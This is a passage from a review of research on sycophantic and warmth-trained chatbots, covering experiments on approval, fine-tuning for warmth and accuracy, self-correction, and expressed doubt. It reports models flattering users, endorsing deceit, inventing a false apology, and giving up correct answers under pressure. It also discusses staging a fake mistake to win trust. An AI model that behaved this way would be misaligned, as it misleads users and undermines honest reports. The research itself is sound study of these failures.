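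Cheng and colleagues did not give any group a neutral answer because, they explain, people often took neutral answers as approval. Without a neutral group, the design can't show how much of each difference came from approval raising people's confidence and how much from disapproval lowering it.

Across the three experiments, people who received approval felt 62%, 43% and 25% more in the right than people who received disapproval. Rough averages worked out from these published percentages are between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 for the approval groups in all three experiments. For the disapproval groups, they are about 3.3 and 3.6 in the imagined disputes, but 4.2 in the live experiment, which concerned people's own conflicts. The live effect was apparently smaller because people who were told they were wrong about their own conflicts stayed more convinced that they were right.

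The live chat also can't show that approval led anyone to a mistaken view. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous kinds of dispute, and no forum had voted on the participants' own disputes. Some of the people the chatbot encouraged may have had nothing to apologise for. The paper's claim that sycophancy distorts judgement therefore rests mainly on the imagined disputes, where there was at least a forum vote to compare with.

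There is better evidence that the approving chatbot gave poor advice regardless of who was right in the conflict. It mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the disapproving chatbot did. Someone who asks for an outside opinion on a quarrel usually needs to hear about the other side, even if the opinion favours them.

### Approval that reads as an objective verdict

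Stanford University's account says participants reported that overly agreeable AIs and other AIs were objective "at the same rate", and concludes that users could not tell when an AI was too agreeable. Fortune (2026) wrote that participants rated the two about equally objective. The evidence for this finding is weaker than either account suggests. The finding matters for perceived authenticity because a user who mistakes approval for an impartial verdict has little reason to discount it.

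After reading the answer or finishing the chat, participants wrote a few sentences about their impression of the AI. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o mark every reflection that described the AI as objective, fair or unbiased. According to the preprint, GPT-4o marked 7% of the reflections on the approving AI and 8% of those on the disapproving one. The difference was not significant (p = .18).

So the result counts only the people who mentioned objectivity without being asked about it. More than nine in ten did not mention it, and their opinions are unknown. The preprint calls the analysis limited and exploratory for this reason. The *Science* version says that participants "frequently" described sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest, which is too strong a word if the share was still around 7%. The added experiment included a rating of objectivity, but the article uses it only to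 examine who was most affected and doesn't compare the average ratings of the two kinds of answer.

Even if participants did rate the two chatbots as equally objective, the result would be hard to interpret, because the disapproving chatbot was biased too. It had been instructed in advance to find the user's behaviour unjustified. Equal ratings would mean that participants missed a bias against them as well as a bias in their favour, which is different from mistaking flattery for balance. Testing for that mistake would require a chatbot that weighed both sides.

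Direct ratings from another group suggest that people do favour an AI that agrees with them. In three experiments, Rathje and colleagues had people discuss political topics such as gun control with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. PsyPost's *sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average* reports that participants saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. These experiments covered politics, where people may expect bias, rather than personal conflicts. Still, the ratings are stronger evidence than the 7% and 8% figures for the worry that people mistake an agreeable AI for an objective one.

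The models' wording helps explain how users could mistake approval for an assessment. The models seldom told users outright that they were right. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed and asked whether this was wrong. The model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" what the relationship was like apart from money.

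Each part of the sentence favours the user, though a reader watching for ordinary praise would find none. "Unconventional" describes a departure from custom, but the question was about deceit. "Seem to stem from" sounds as cautious as a case report, though the model had only the user's account. The sentence then moves from what the user did to why, and supplies a flattering motive. The girlfriend, who believed a false story for two years, appears only as the subject of an inquiry.

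In a plainer case, a user had hung rubbish bags on a tree because a park had no bins. The top human reply explained that parks leave out bins so that visitors will take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. Here too, judging the intention and blaming the circumstances avoids the need to defend the act.

Cheng and colleagues found that approval had stronger effects on people who saw the adviser as more objective, leaving them feeling more in the right and less willing to repair the conflict. The researchers take this as evidence that perceived objectivity makes sycophancy more harmful. This is plausible, but they didn't assign participants to see the adviser as objective, and people who had just accepted a favourable verdict might well call its source objective afterwards.

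Jurafsky, the paper's senior author, told Stanford University that users know models flatter, but that the team was surprised that users don't realise how flattery affects them. Someone can believe that chatbots flatter people in general and still think a chatbot's approval of their own guest list is deserved.

### Changing the tone or the stated source

If neutral wording makes approval more powerful by disguising it, approval should have less effect in a friendly voice. The first experiment tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite each answer in the casual, intimate voice of a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you". Participants read either approval or disapproval, in either this warm voice or a machine-like tone.

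Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of perhaps half a point, judging by the width of the published intervals, but it is very unlikely to have missed one comparable to the two-point effect of approval. People accepted approval from a chatbot that sounded like a machine about as readily as from one that sounded like a friend, so sounding human seems unnecessary, at least for influencing how people judge themselves.

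Tone did affect what participants thought of the AI. Its approval raised their moral trust less when its tone was warm than when it was machine-like, which resembles Sun and Wang's finding that compliments made an agreeing chatbot seem less sincere. The size of this difference is uncertain. The *Science* version reports 0.57 points, with an interval from −1.14 to zero. The preprint reports 0.63 points (−1.16 to −0.10) for moral trust and gives the *Science* version's figures for the wish to return, so one version may have reported a number for the wrong outcome.

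The second experiment used only the machine-like answers and told half of the participants that a person had written them. This label raised every rating of the adviser, and moral trust rose most, by 1.09 points. It did not significantly change how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Those who thought an AI had written the answer trusted it less but were influenced about as much, so trust ratings alone would have wrongly suggested that the AI label protected them.

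The same experiment is also relevant to Sun and Wang's weaker finding, that agreement in a neutral tone makes a chatbot seem more authentic. All of its answers were neutral in tone, and approval raised moral trust by 0.68 points, with an interval of 0.26 to 1.09. The experiment compared approval with a rebuke rather than a balanced reply, and moral trust covers more than sincerity. Even so, the result adds to Sun and Wang's evidence that agreement in a neutral tone can earn trust.

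### Does disagreement make people think harder?

Cheng and colleagues measured what people concluded but had little evidence of how carefully they had considered the advice. Braden Hall and William Hart examined that question more directly in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots: one that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model without special instructions.

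People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again than those who talked to the challenging one. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking more fully, which Hall and Hart interpret as greater cognitive engagement, meaning more effort to work through a problem themselves. The default chatbot was similar to the validating one in how much people liked it, enjoyed it and were engaged.

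The default group serves as something like the middle condition that Cheng and colleagues lacked. Ordinary and deliberately validating chatbots had similar effects, so an instruction to validate apparently adds little to what a popular model already does. Being challenged did change how people behaved. This is consistent with the check in which ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often as the approving chatbot did.

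Longer replies are weak evidence of closer scrutiny, though. People will write more to a chatbot that challenges them because they have something to answer, even if they never consider whether it is right. Someone told that a friend might have had reasons for cancelling may write two hundred words about other things the friend has done, to build a case against the friend. Scrutiny can also be brief, as when a user asks the chatbot, "How would you know that?"

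The fuller explanations that Hall and Hart found are more encouraging than length alone, because people who spell out their reasoning are more likely to notice a gap in it. Even then, users may examine only their own position and not the chatbot's claims. To tell which, researchers would have to sort the replies by whether users ask for reasons, raise the other person's side, correct the chatbot or only repeat the complaint. Felt learning has a similar weakness, since people can leave a stimulating conversation with a strong sense of insight but nothing they can use.

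Research on students links agreement from AI to less effort, but only through questionnaires. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* found that students who saw their AI tutor as more sycophantic regulated their own studying less and depended on AI more. Students who saw more intellectual pushback showed the opposite pattern. The paper presents these results as a chain of associations, which could run the other way, since a student who wants quick answers may ask questions that get agreeable replies.

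McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Liao and Sundar also gave people a website they had built for verifying answers, and found that such tools can make users more sceptical. They varied how conversational the chatbot was, but not whether it agreed with the user.

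The most direct evidence on agreement and checking is still the small programming study by Bo and colleagues, in which students looked for planted errors. Personal conflicts contain no planted errors, but people can still check the advice they get. A researcher could record whether they ask the chatbot to argue the other person's case, show the exchange to a friend, or put the question to the person they quarrelled with. Cheng and colleagues measured none of these and, according to Lee, neither did Hall and Hart.

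### Could some agreement be useful?

Meng's letter also raised the concern that reducing sycophancy could reduce the empathy and ease of use that attract people to these systems. A research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology goes further and doubts that sycophancy is always harmful. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* reports that Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are still studying AI as an adviser in economic decisions, where facts matter more than in a quarrel.

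Raux and Zuo distinguish numerical sycophancy, in which a model moves its answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance in the wording. If a user guesses that a house is worth $400,000 and the evidence points to $340,000, a model that answers $380,000 is numerically sycophantic even if its wording is curt. They are first measuring both kinds in leading models. They then plan to vary the two separately, record how far people's opinions shift, and test whether their decisions improve. They suspect that encouragement might help an unsure beginner but only irritate an experienced manager.

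The project has no results yet, so it gives no reason to revise the findings on personal conflicts. Its distinction still helps with Meng's concern, because the experiment on tone had already partly separated tone from verdict. Participants who read a disapproving answer in a friend's voice were about as willing to make amends as those who read one in a machine's voice. A developer could therefore keep the kind tone and change the verdict. Cheng's team told Stanford University that even instructing a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

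A company that made its chatbot warmer but less approving could still expect users to be less willing to return. In that experiment, approval raised people's wish to return by 0.83 points, while a warm tone did not significantly change it. This is why Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem.

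## What training for warmth does to accuracy

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone, the verdict was the same in either voice, so a sincere-sounding style could affect only how people treated the answer. But developers often give a chatbot its manner through further training, which can also change its answers.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five 2024 models to sound warmer (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*, 2026). On average, the warm versions' factual error rate was about 7 percentage points higher than the originals'. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes that warmth was the cause.

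### Making five models warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues took about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly and sorted them by kind of request, such as factual, creative or technical. They sampled each kind equally so that the models would not learn to be warm on only one kind of task. This left 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend". The researchers told it to use empathy, reassurance and an informal "we", and to keep every fact unchanged.

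The researchers then fine-tuned five models, which means they trained the finished models a little further on chosen examples. The models were two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), Mistral-Small, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and GPT-4o.

To score warmth, they used GPT-2, a small older model, to calculate how probable each reply would be after different openings. In simplified form:

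warmth = log P(reply | "My friend said") − log P(reply | "The stranger said")

The full measure also uses lovers, mentors and idols on the warm side, and enemies, examiners and dictators on the cold side. Warmth scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes.

The score is rough. Shi and colleagues found that it matched people's judgments of which of two replies was more empathetic in only 31% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Empathy is not quite the same as warmth, though, and Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate the replies, who found the fine-tuned models warmer.

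### The rise in errors

The researchers asked each original model and its warm version the same questions. They took 500 questions from each of three tests and all 125 from a fourth. GPT-4o marked the free-text answers.

| Test | Type of question | Rise in error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam cases, reworded as questions about a relative | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a common misconception | 8.4 |
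| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and other false claims | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the test. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that warmth training added 7.43 percentage points to the error rate.

Some of the wrong answers sound candid. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives two replies to a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model answered that he killed himself in Berlin. The model trained for warmth replied, "Many believe that Adolf Hitler did indeed escape", and conceded that there was "no definitive proof". The concession sounds careful, but it makes a settled question seem open.

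The study's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, gives another example. Asked who had resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral-Small apologised for "the mix-up earlier", thanked the user for pointing it out and named John Swinney. There had been no earlier exchange, and the right answer was Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded.

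The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.24 points.

According to the preprint, sadness widened the gap in Qwen, from 9.7 to 20.8 points, and in both Llama models. The gap narrowed in Mistral-Small, from 15.1 to 9.2, and in GPT-4o, the most capable of the five models, from 4.1 to 2.3. The average of 11.9 therefore hides opposite effects in different models.

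In another variation, the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Warm models then had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals. In the same analysis, the gap was 7.6 points when the user stated no false belief, so the extra sycophancy that came with warmth accounts for about 3.4 points. When users expressed both an emotion and a false belief, the gap was 12.1 points.

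### Where "10 to 30 percentage points" comes from

The averages above range from about 5 to 12 points, but the abstract in *Nature* gives the rise in errors as 10 to 30. The preprint's breakdown by model suggests an explanation. It covers five models and 18 versions of the questions, with and without each personal remark and false belief, for a total of 90 combinations, each averaged over the four tests.

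The losses range from 0.25 points, for the smaller Llama on unaltered questions, to 27.5 points, for Qwen when a sad user stated a false belief. They are at least 10 points in 32 of the 90 combinations, and 28 of those 32 are for Mistral-Small and Qwen. GPT-4o's losses run from about 2 to 8 points, below the abstract's range of 10 to 30. That range seems to describe roughly the worst third of the results, and 7.43 points is a better figure for the typical effect.

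The figure changed again in the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement, where Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that training for warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", presenting percentage points as per cent. Qwen's accuracy in its worst case fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, a drop of 27.5 percentage points, or 36%. GPT-4o's accuracy on unaltered questions fell from 91.9% to 87.8%.

### What the controls rule out

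Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. They tested the models' general capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Four of the five models scored about as well as before. The smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU, although it had lost almost nothing on the unaltered factual questions. So the larger models apparently still had the knowledge, and their errors appeared when they answered in open conversation.

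Warm and original versions of the models refused harmful requests at similar rates on the AdvBench test, so the training did not make them less careful in general. This may not hold for every model. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that training on replies rewritten in a similarly warm style weakened refusals in some small models, whereas training on warm replies to blunt, sceptical users strengthened them.

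Answer length explains little of warmth's effect on accuracy. Warm answers averaged 734 characters and original ones 877. Longer answers were more accurate by 0.32 points per 100 characters, so the 143-character difference accounts for about half a point. After controlling for length, the effect of warmth was still 6.99 points.

In the most important check, the researchers trained models for a cold tone. They fine-tuned Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. Changes in error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise, and the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the comparisons. So fine-tuning on these conversations does not by itself cause the warm models' loss of accuracy.

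The cold models are not a neutral comparison, however, because terse, direct answers may themselves be more accurate. The larger Llama did improve after cold training. Such a gain could hide damage that training on the conversations did to all the fine-tuned models. The researchers would have needed a third version, trained on ChatGPT's original replies, to rule this out.

Finally, they left three of the models untrained and put the request for warmth in a hidden instruction. Accuracy often fell here too, but by less than after training and not consistently. The preprint reports this test for two models. Qwen's accuracy fell by 4.1 points on unaltered questions and by 9.3 when the user stated a false belief, while the larger Llama's rose by 4.4 points on unaltered questions. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that an instruction to be agreeable also had mixed effects on 13 small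 open models, making some more sycophantic and others less, and leaving the rest unchanged.

### Why warmth might cost accuracy

People who want to be kind often soften bad news or avoid contradicting someone. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn this association from human writing, so training them to use friendlier wording also makes them more accommodating. On this account, a model trained to write "I'm so sorry you're feeling that way" also becomes more likely to tell the user they are right.

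The results fit this idea, particularly the larger gap when users state false beliefs. But the researchers did not test it directly by measuring how often warmth and accommodation occur together in the training text, or by checking whether models that had seen less of such text lost less accuracy. They also name a rival explanation, that the association comes from the people who rate answers during training and prefer a warm reply to a correct one. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training on ratings increases sycophancy if agreeing replies are overrepresented among those that score highest.

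In a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers at Anthropic adjusted the internal representations of emotion concepts. Weakening positive ones such as "loving" and "happy" made the model less sycophantic but harsher. This is some evidence that warmth and agreement are connected inside the model, but it can't show where the connection came from, since the model had already learned from both human text and ratings.

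GPT-4o may simply have softened some corrections when it rewrote the training replies, despite its instructions. The models would then have learned to accommodate users from those examples, not from an association they had learned earlier. The researchers compared 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies with their originals, which was enough to catch a common fault but not an occasional one.

### Retraining with the tone left alone

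Shi and colleagues supplied the missing version. They rebuilt the training set from the same source, enlarged it to 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters, two of them from 2025. They trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on replies rewritten using the earlier study's instruction for warmth. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the three tests that both studies used in comparable form.

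| Model and test | Before | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, TriviaQA | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1, TruthfulQA | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1, MedQA | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| Qwen3, TruthfulQA | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen3, MedQA | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, TriviaQA | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1, TruthfulQA | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MedQA | 68 | 58 | 59 |

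Training on the original replies lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points across the nine rows, and training on the warm ones lowered them by 5.9. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the drop came from the conversations themselves. The training data consisted of long, mixed chats, while the tests consist of single factual questions, and a model that adapts to the chats may get worse at answering such questions.

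The conclusion is convincing for these small models. It applies less clearly to the models in *Nature*, because cold training on the same kind of conversations did not harm the larger Llama, Qwen or GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues also trained their models on about five times as many conversations, even counting the earlier study's two passes, and tested them on multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA. That format could miss the disputed effect, because Ibrahim and colleagues found the loss of accuracy in free-text answers, while most of their warm models did as well as before on multiple choice.

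Some of Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that warmth can reduce accuracy. When they gave the warm instruction to a Llama 3.1 model that had not been trained for warmth, its score fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA, so unsuitable training data cannot explain those losses. Yet the same instruction raised the model's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a long, detailed prompt helped a weak model organise its work.

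They also tested emotional remarks on a different set of fine-tuned models. On average across sad, angry, happy and desperate users, these remarks lowered the warm models' accuracy on the three tests in the table by only about one point more than they lowered the original models'. This gives little support to the finding about vulnerable users, though an average over four emotions could hide an effect of sadness alone.

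### Training remedies and newer models

If unsuitable data causes much of the damage, better-matched data should prevent it. Shi and colleagues built a smaller set of 4,803 examples from sources similar to their tests. Models trained on warm answers to these questions lost an average of only 0.6 points on the same three tests. Some of this improvement is expected, because part of the training material came from the same collections as the test questions.

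Warm training still lowered honesty scores by 9 to 23 points on MASK, which measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true. Shi and colleagues then varied the tone by subject, using a direct tone for mathematics, a firm one for correcting users and a warm one for emotional support. All three models scored 7 to 29 points higher on MASK with this mixture than with uniform warmth, although two still scored below their starting level. The mixture improved empathy less reliably.

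Rewarding empathy directly had a similar drawback. In a single trial with Qwen 2.5, this raised the empathy score from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about 6 points. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists.

In December 2025, Anthropic cited a trade-off between warmth and avoiding sycophancy to explain how its Claude models performed when they took over older conversations partway through. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of cases and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. In 2026, the company reported that Opus 4.7, after training on new examples of personal guidance, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice. Successive releases differ in many ways, so this comparison cannot show how much the new examples contributed. It also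 concerns advice, not facts.

Tests of the newest models have used instructions instead of retraining. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all of them, but it also made seven more likely to withhold validation that the user deserved. About half of these new failures were severe. *FIGS* also tried an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth on four models, and two of them still became too cold.

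## Blunt answers, admitted mistakes and expressed doubt

There is little evidence that bluntness makes a chatbot seem more sincere, although some users take a rougher manner as a sign of honesty. Models often became colder when instructed to put accuracy first. There is better evidence for admitting mistakes, since a chatbot that corrected itself earned more trust than one corrected by something else. Expressed doubt can help people reject wrong answers, but how much it helps depends on how often the chatbot also expresses doubt about right ones.

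### Is a rude chatbot an honest one?

The idea that bluntness can seem authentic comes from *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Sixty people talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 about a stressful deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and a team project in trouble. They could change its personality with eight sliders, for traits such as decency, vibrancy and neuroticism. One sample setting was a "Blunt Expert".

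In written comments afterwards, two people said that a "more rough and honest" style was closer to how a friend talks. The researchers took this as a sign that a chatbot doesn't always have to be polite to seem authentic. But two comments are limited evidence for a general claim, and one of the two people was also among the participants who found some settings unpleasant or rude. Another participant complained that the chatbot's harshness was affecting "how I see my team and my ability to lead".

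Most people's settings also favoured courtesy. The most common type of personality at the end of each conversation scored high on decency, and 47% to 58% of participants chose it, depending on the task. One participant said that raising this trait turned the chatbot from "borderline rude" to "respectful". Some participants wanted a plainer manner in the conversation about the deadline, where 38% settled on a reserved assistant that scored low on most traits except helpfulness.

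The two comments are odd because the participants controlled the sliders, so they knew that the roughness was a setting. A friend's rough remark, by contrast, can suggest honesty because the friend risks a quarrel by making it.

Politeness mostly worked better in related experiments. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) describes a study by Cox and colleagues that compared chatbot tones. Politeness persuaded people most and caused the least anger and surprise, while direct tones drew negative reactions. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, authoritative wording had no effect on trust, and a pessimistic attitude lowered trust by 0.22 points compared with an optimistic one. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children trusted a chatbot less if it was mean or dismissive, or too casual about something serious.

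These results concern trust and persuasion, and a chatbot can seem sincere without being persuasive. Sun and Wang did measure authenticity and found almost no difference between a neutral and a complimentary tone. Averaged over the adapting and balanced versions, the neutral tone scored 3.90 and the complimentary one 3.79. However, a neutral tone is not the same as a blunt one. A direct test would give people identical answers in blunt and polite wording, then record how sincere the chatbot seemed and which answers they accepted.

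The best tone probably also depends on the task. *Mind the Style* (2026) notes that direct wording can seem clearer and more efficient but less warm, while friendly wording can seem out of place when people just want to get something done. For example, someone looking up a train time may welcome an abrupt reply, but the same tone would hurt someone who has just been bereaved.

### A chatbot that corrects itself

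*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) tested what happens when a friendly chatbot gets something wrong. The study recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with "Drew", a chatbot that asked about their day and mentioned that its favourite cuisine was Italian. Drew then made a false claim about health, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how much they believed the claim, and the small talk resumed.

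Finally, participants received a correction from Drew itself, from an expert chatbot called "Dr. Kerry", or from a webpage. Sen and Lee wrote the corrections to ask for the participant's reasoning, challenge it with evidence and invite reflection. All ratings used seven-point scales.

| Source of the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
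| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections worked, and they did not differ significantly in how much they changed beliefs (p = .638). The groups were small, though, so the experiment could have missed a difference of more than half a point. Drew scored significantly higher on trustworthiness than Dr. Kerry (p = .032) and the webpage (p = .022), and significantly higher than both on expertise.

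Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction was the only method that did not damage the credibility of the chatbot, Drew. The experiment can't show this, because it had no group in which Drew made no mistake and none in which the mistake went uncorrected. Drew was rated higher after correcting itself than after something else corrected it, but the ratings don't show whether its credibility rose, fell or stayed the same. Some participants in the self-correction group said their trust had not fully recovered.

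It is also unclear whether people rewarded the admission or the explanation that came with it. In the self-correction group, Drew presented good evidence at the end of the chat. In the expert group, Dr. Kerry did this, and participants rated Dr. Kerry's expertise at 5.59, almost the same as the 5.52 Drew received after correcting itself. Perhaps people give a high expertise rating to whichever chatbot explains the facts. A study could test this by having Drew give the same explanation with and without admitting that it had been wrong.

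The number of participants is also unclear. The paper describes three groups of 40, but its main test, F(2,99), implies 102 cases. The reported correlations fit groups of 33, 33 and 36. The losses were therefore fairly even across the groups, but they could still bias the ratings if the people who dropped out were those who disliked a correction.

### Does liking the chatbot help?

Among people whom Drew corrected, those who said they had shared more about themselves with it changed their beliefs more (r = .382). The correlation was close to zero in the other two groups. In a statistical model that combined four measures of the relationship, people who liked Drew more also changed their beliefs more, again only when Drew corrected itself. Sen and Lee suggest that rapport makes a correction more effective if the same chatbot delivers it, and they advise designers to treat small talk as "groundwork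 for future repair and persuasion".

The link is probably weaker than the paper's headline figure suggests. The paper reports that its statistical model explained 82.5% of the variation in belief change, which is surprisingly high beside a correlation of .382. The reported statistics fit a calculation for 33 people that left out the constant term and so measured variation around zero instead of around the average. If so, the share explained, calculated the usual way, would be about 30%.

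The direction of the link is uncertain too. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the chat, so being convinced by Drew may have made people feel closer to it. The difference between the correlations under self-correction and expert correction was also only just significant (p = .045).

Small talk made the self-correcting Drew seem open, but it made Drew seem manipulative when something else exposed the mistake. One participant in the expert group decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

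### Would a false correction work as well?

Sen and Lee staged Drew's admission by choosing the mistake and preparing the correction themselves, so Drew had not rechecked its facts and found an error. The correction was accurate, but it gave no basis for what three participants concluded about Drew. One said it showed that Drew "learns and updates his sources", and another said it made Drew "appear more honest". A third wrote that "misinformation on a small scale makes the bot feel more real".

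Sen and Lee did not run a harder test, in which the correction replaces a true statement with a false one. Their participants' reasons for trusting Drew, such as its willingness to admit a mistake, would apply equally to a false correction. The chatbot would have to support such a correction with bad evidence, which some people would notice but many might not. Sen and Lee cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

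False corrections can occur without anyone designing them. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm version of Mistral-Small apologised for a mix-up that had never happened. Models can also give in to a user who keeps pressing for a wrong answer, as in Naveed and Fain's test. When a model gives up a correct answer under pressure and says "you're right, I made a mistake", that admission is false. A user who takes the apology as a sign of honesty will trust the wrong answer more than the right one it replaced.

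Developers might also be tempted to have a chatbot make a harmless mistake early on and promptly fix it. According to Sen and Lee, Bluvstein and colleagues found that agents who corrected their own errors seemed more humanlike and capable than agents who made none. The trick may not work for long, since Sen and Lee also cite research on robots in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after repeated failures. Sen and Lee's own experiment covered a single mistake.

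### How people react to doubt

Readers are very sensitive to the wording of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of those beginning "I'm completely sure it's". Even changing "I'm pretty sure it's" to "I'm pretty confident it's" raised reliance from 52% to 84%. The chat models in the study most often expressed doubt with "I'm not sure", which gives readers little reason to use the answer.

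Reducing people's reliance on a model is useful only if they mostly rely less on its wrong answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of expressed doubt in a preregistered experiment with 404 people, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. Expressions of doubt reduced overreliance and made people's own answers to medical questions more accurate, particularly when the doubt was in the first person. More personal wording made people more careful in this experiment, although elsewhere it has tended to raise concerns about misplaced trust.

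### What a hedge tells the reader

A hedge, a phrase that expresses doubt, is informative if it appears in a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose the leaflet writer asks a chatbot for 100 museum dates, and 80 of the answers are right. The chatbot hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
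| With a hedge | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| Without a hedge | 8 | 68 | 10.5% |
| All answers | 20 | 80 | 20% |

The first row is an application of Bayes' theorem, which gives the chance that an answer is wrong once the reader has seen a hedge:

P(wrong | hedge) = (0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 50%.

Without a hedge, the chance of error is 0.08 / 0.76, or about 10.5%. The writer can save time by checking the 24 hedged dates first, which would catch 12 of the 20 errors. The other 8 errors are in the unhedged dates, so with two thousand copies about to be printed, it would still be sensible to check those too.

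Now suppose the chatbot expresses doubt about 30% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Six wrong answers and 24 right ones are hedged, so a hedged answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, the same as any other answer. This chatbot may sound modest, but the writer can't use its doubt to decide which dates to check.

Both chatbots write "I'm not sure about this one", so the writer could tell them apart only by checking some dates with that warning and some without it.

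### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, directly compared well-placed and badly placed hedges, using recordings of a person and an AI playing a puzzle game. The person could see the finished pattern and told the AI what to place from the 24 pieces it could see. The person might ask for "the pink spiral piece" when there were two. The AI often just repeated the description, so the person couldn't tell which piece it had chosen.

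The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people in the UK, who took the role of the person giving instructions. For each move, participants rated how likely it was to be correct and chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions. In one, the researchers used the right answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. In another, they added the same hedges wherever the model's own estimates showed high uncertainty.

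The paper calls the acceptance gap "action discrimination". The gaps below are the published figures, which can differ by 0.1 from gaps calculated from the rounded percentages.

| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Acceptance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Exact description of the piece added | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
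| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
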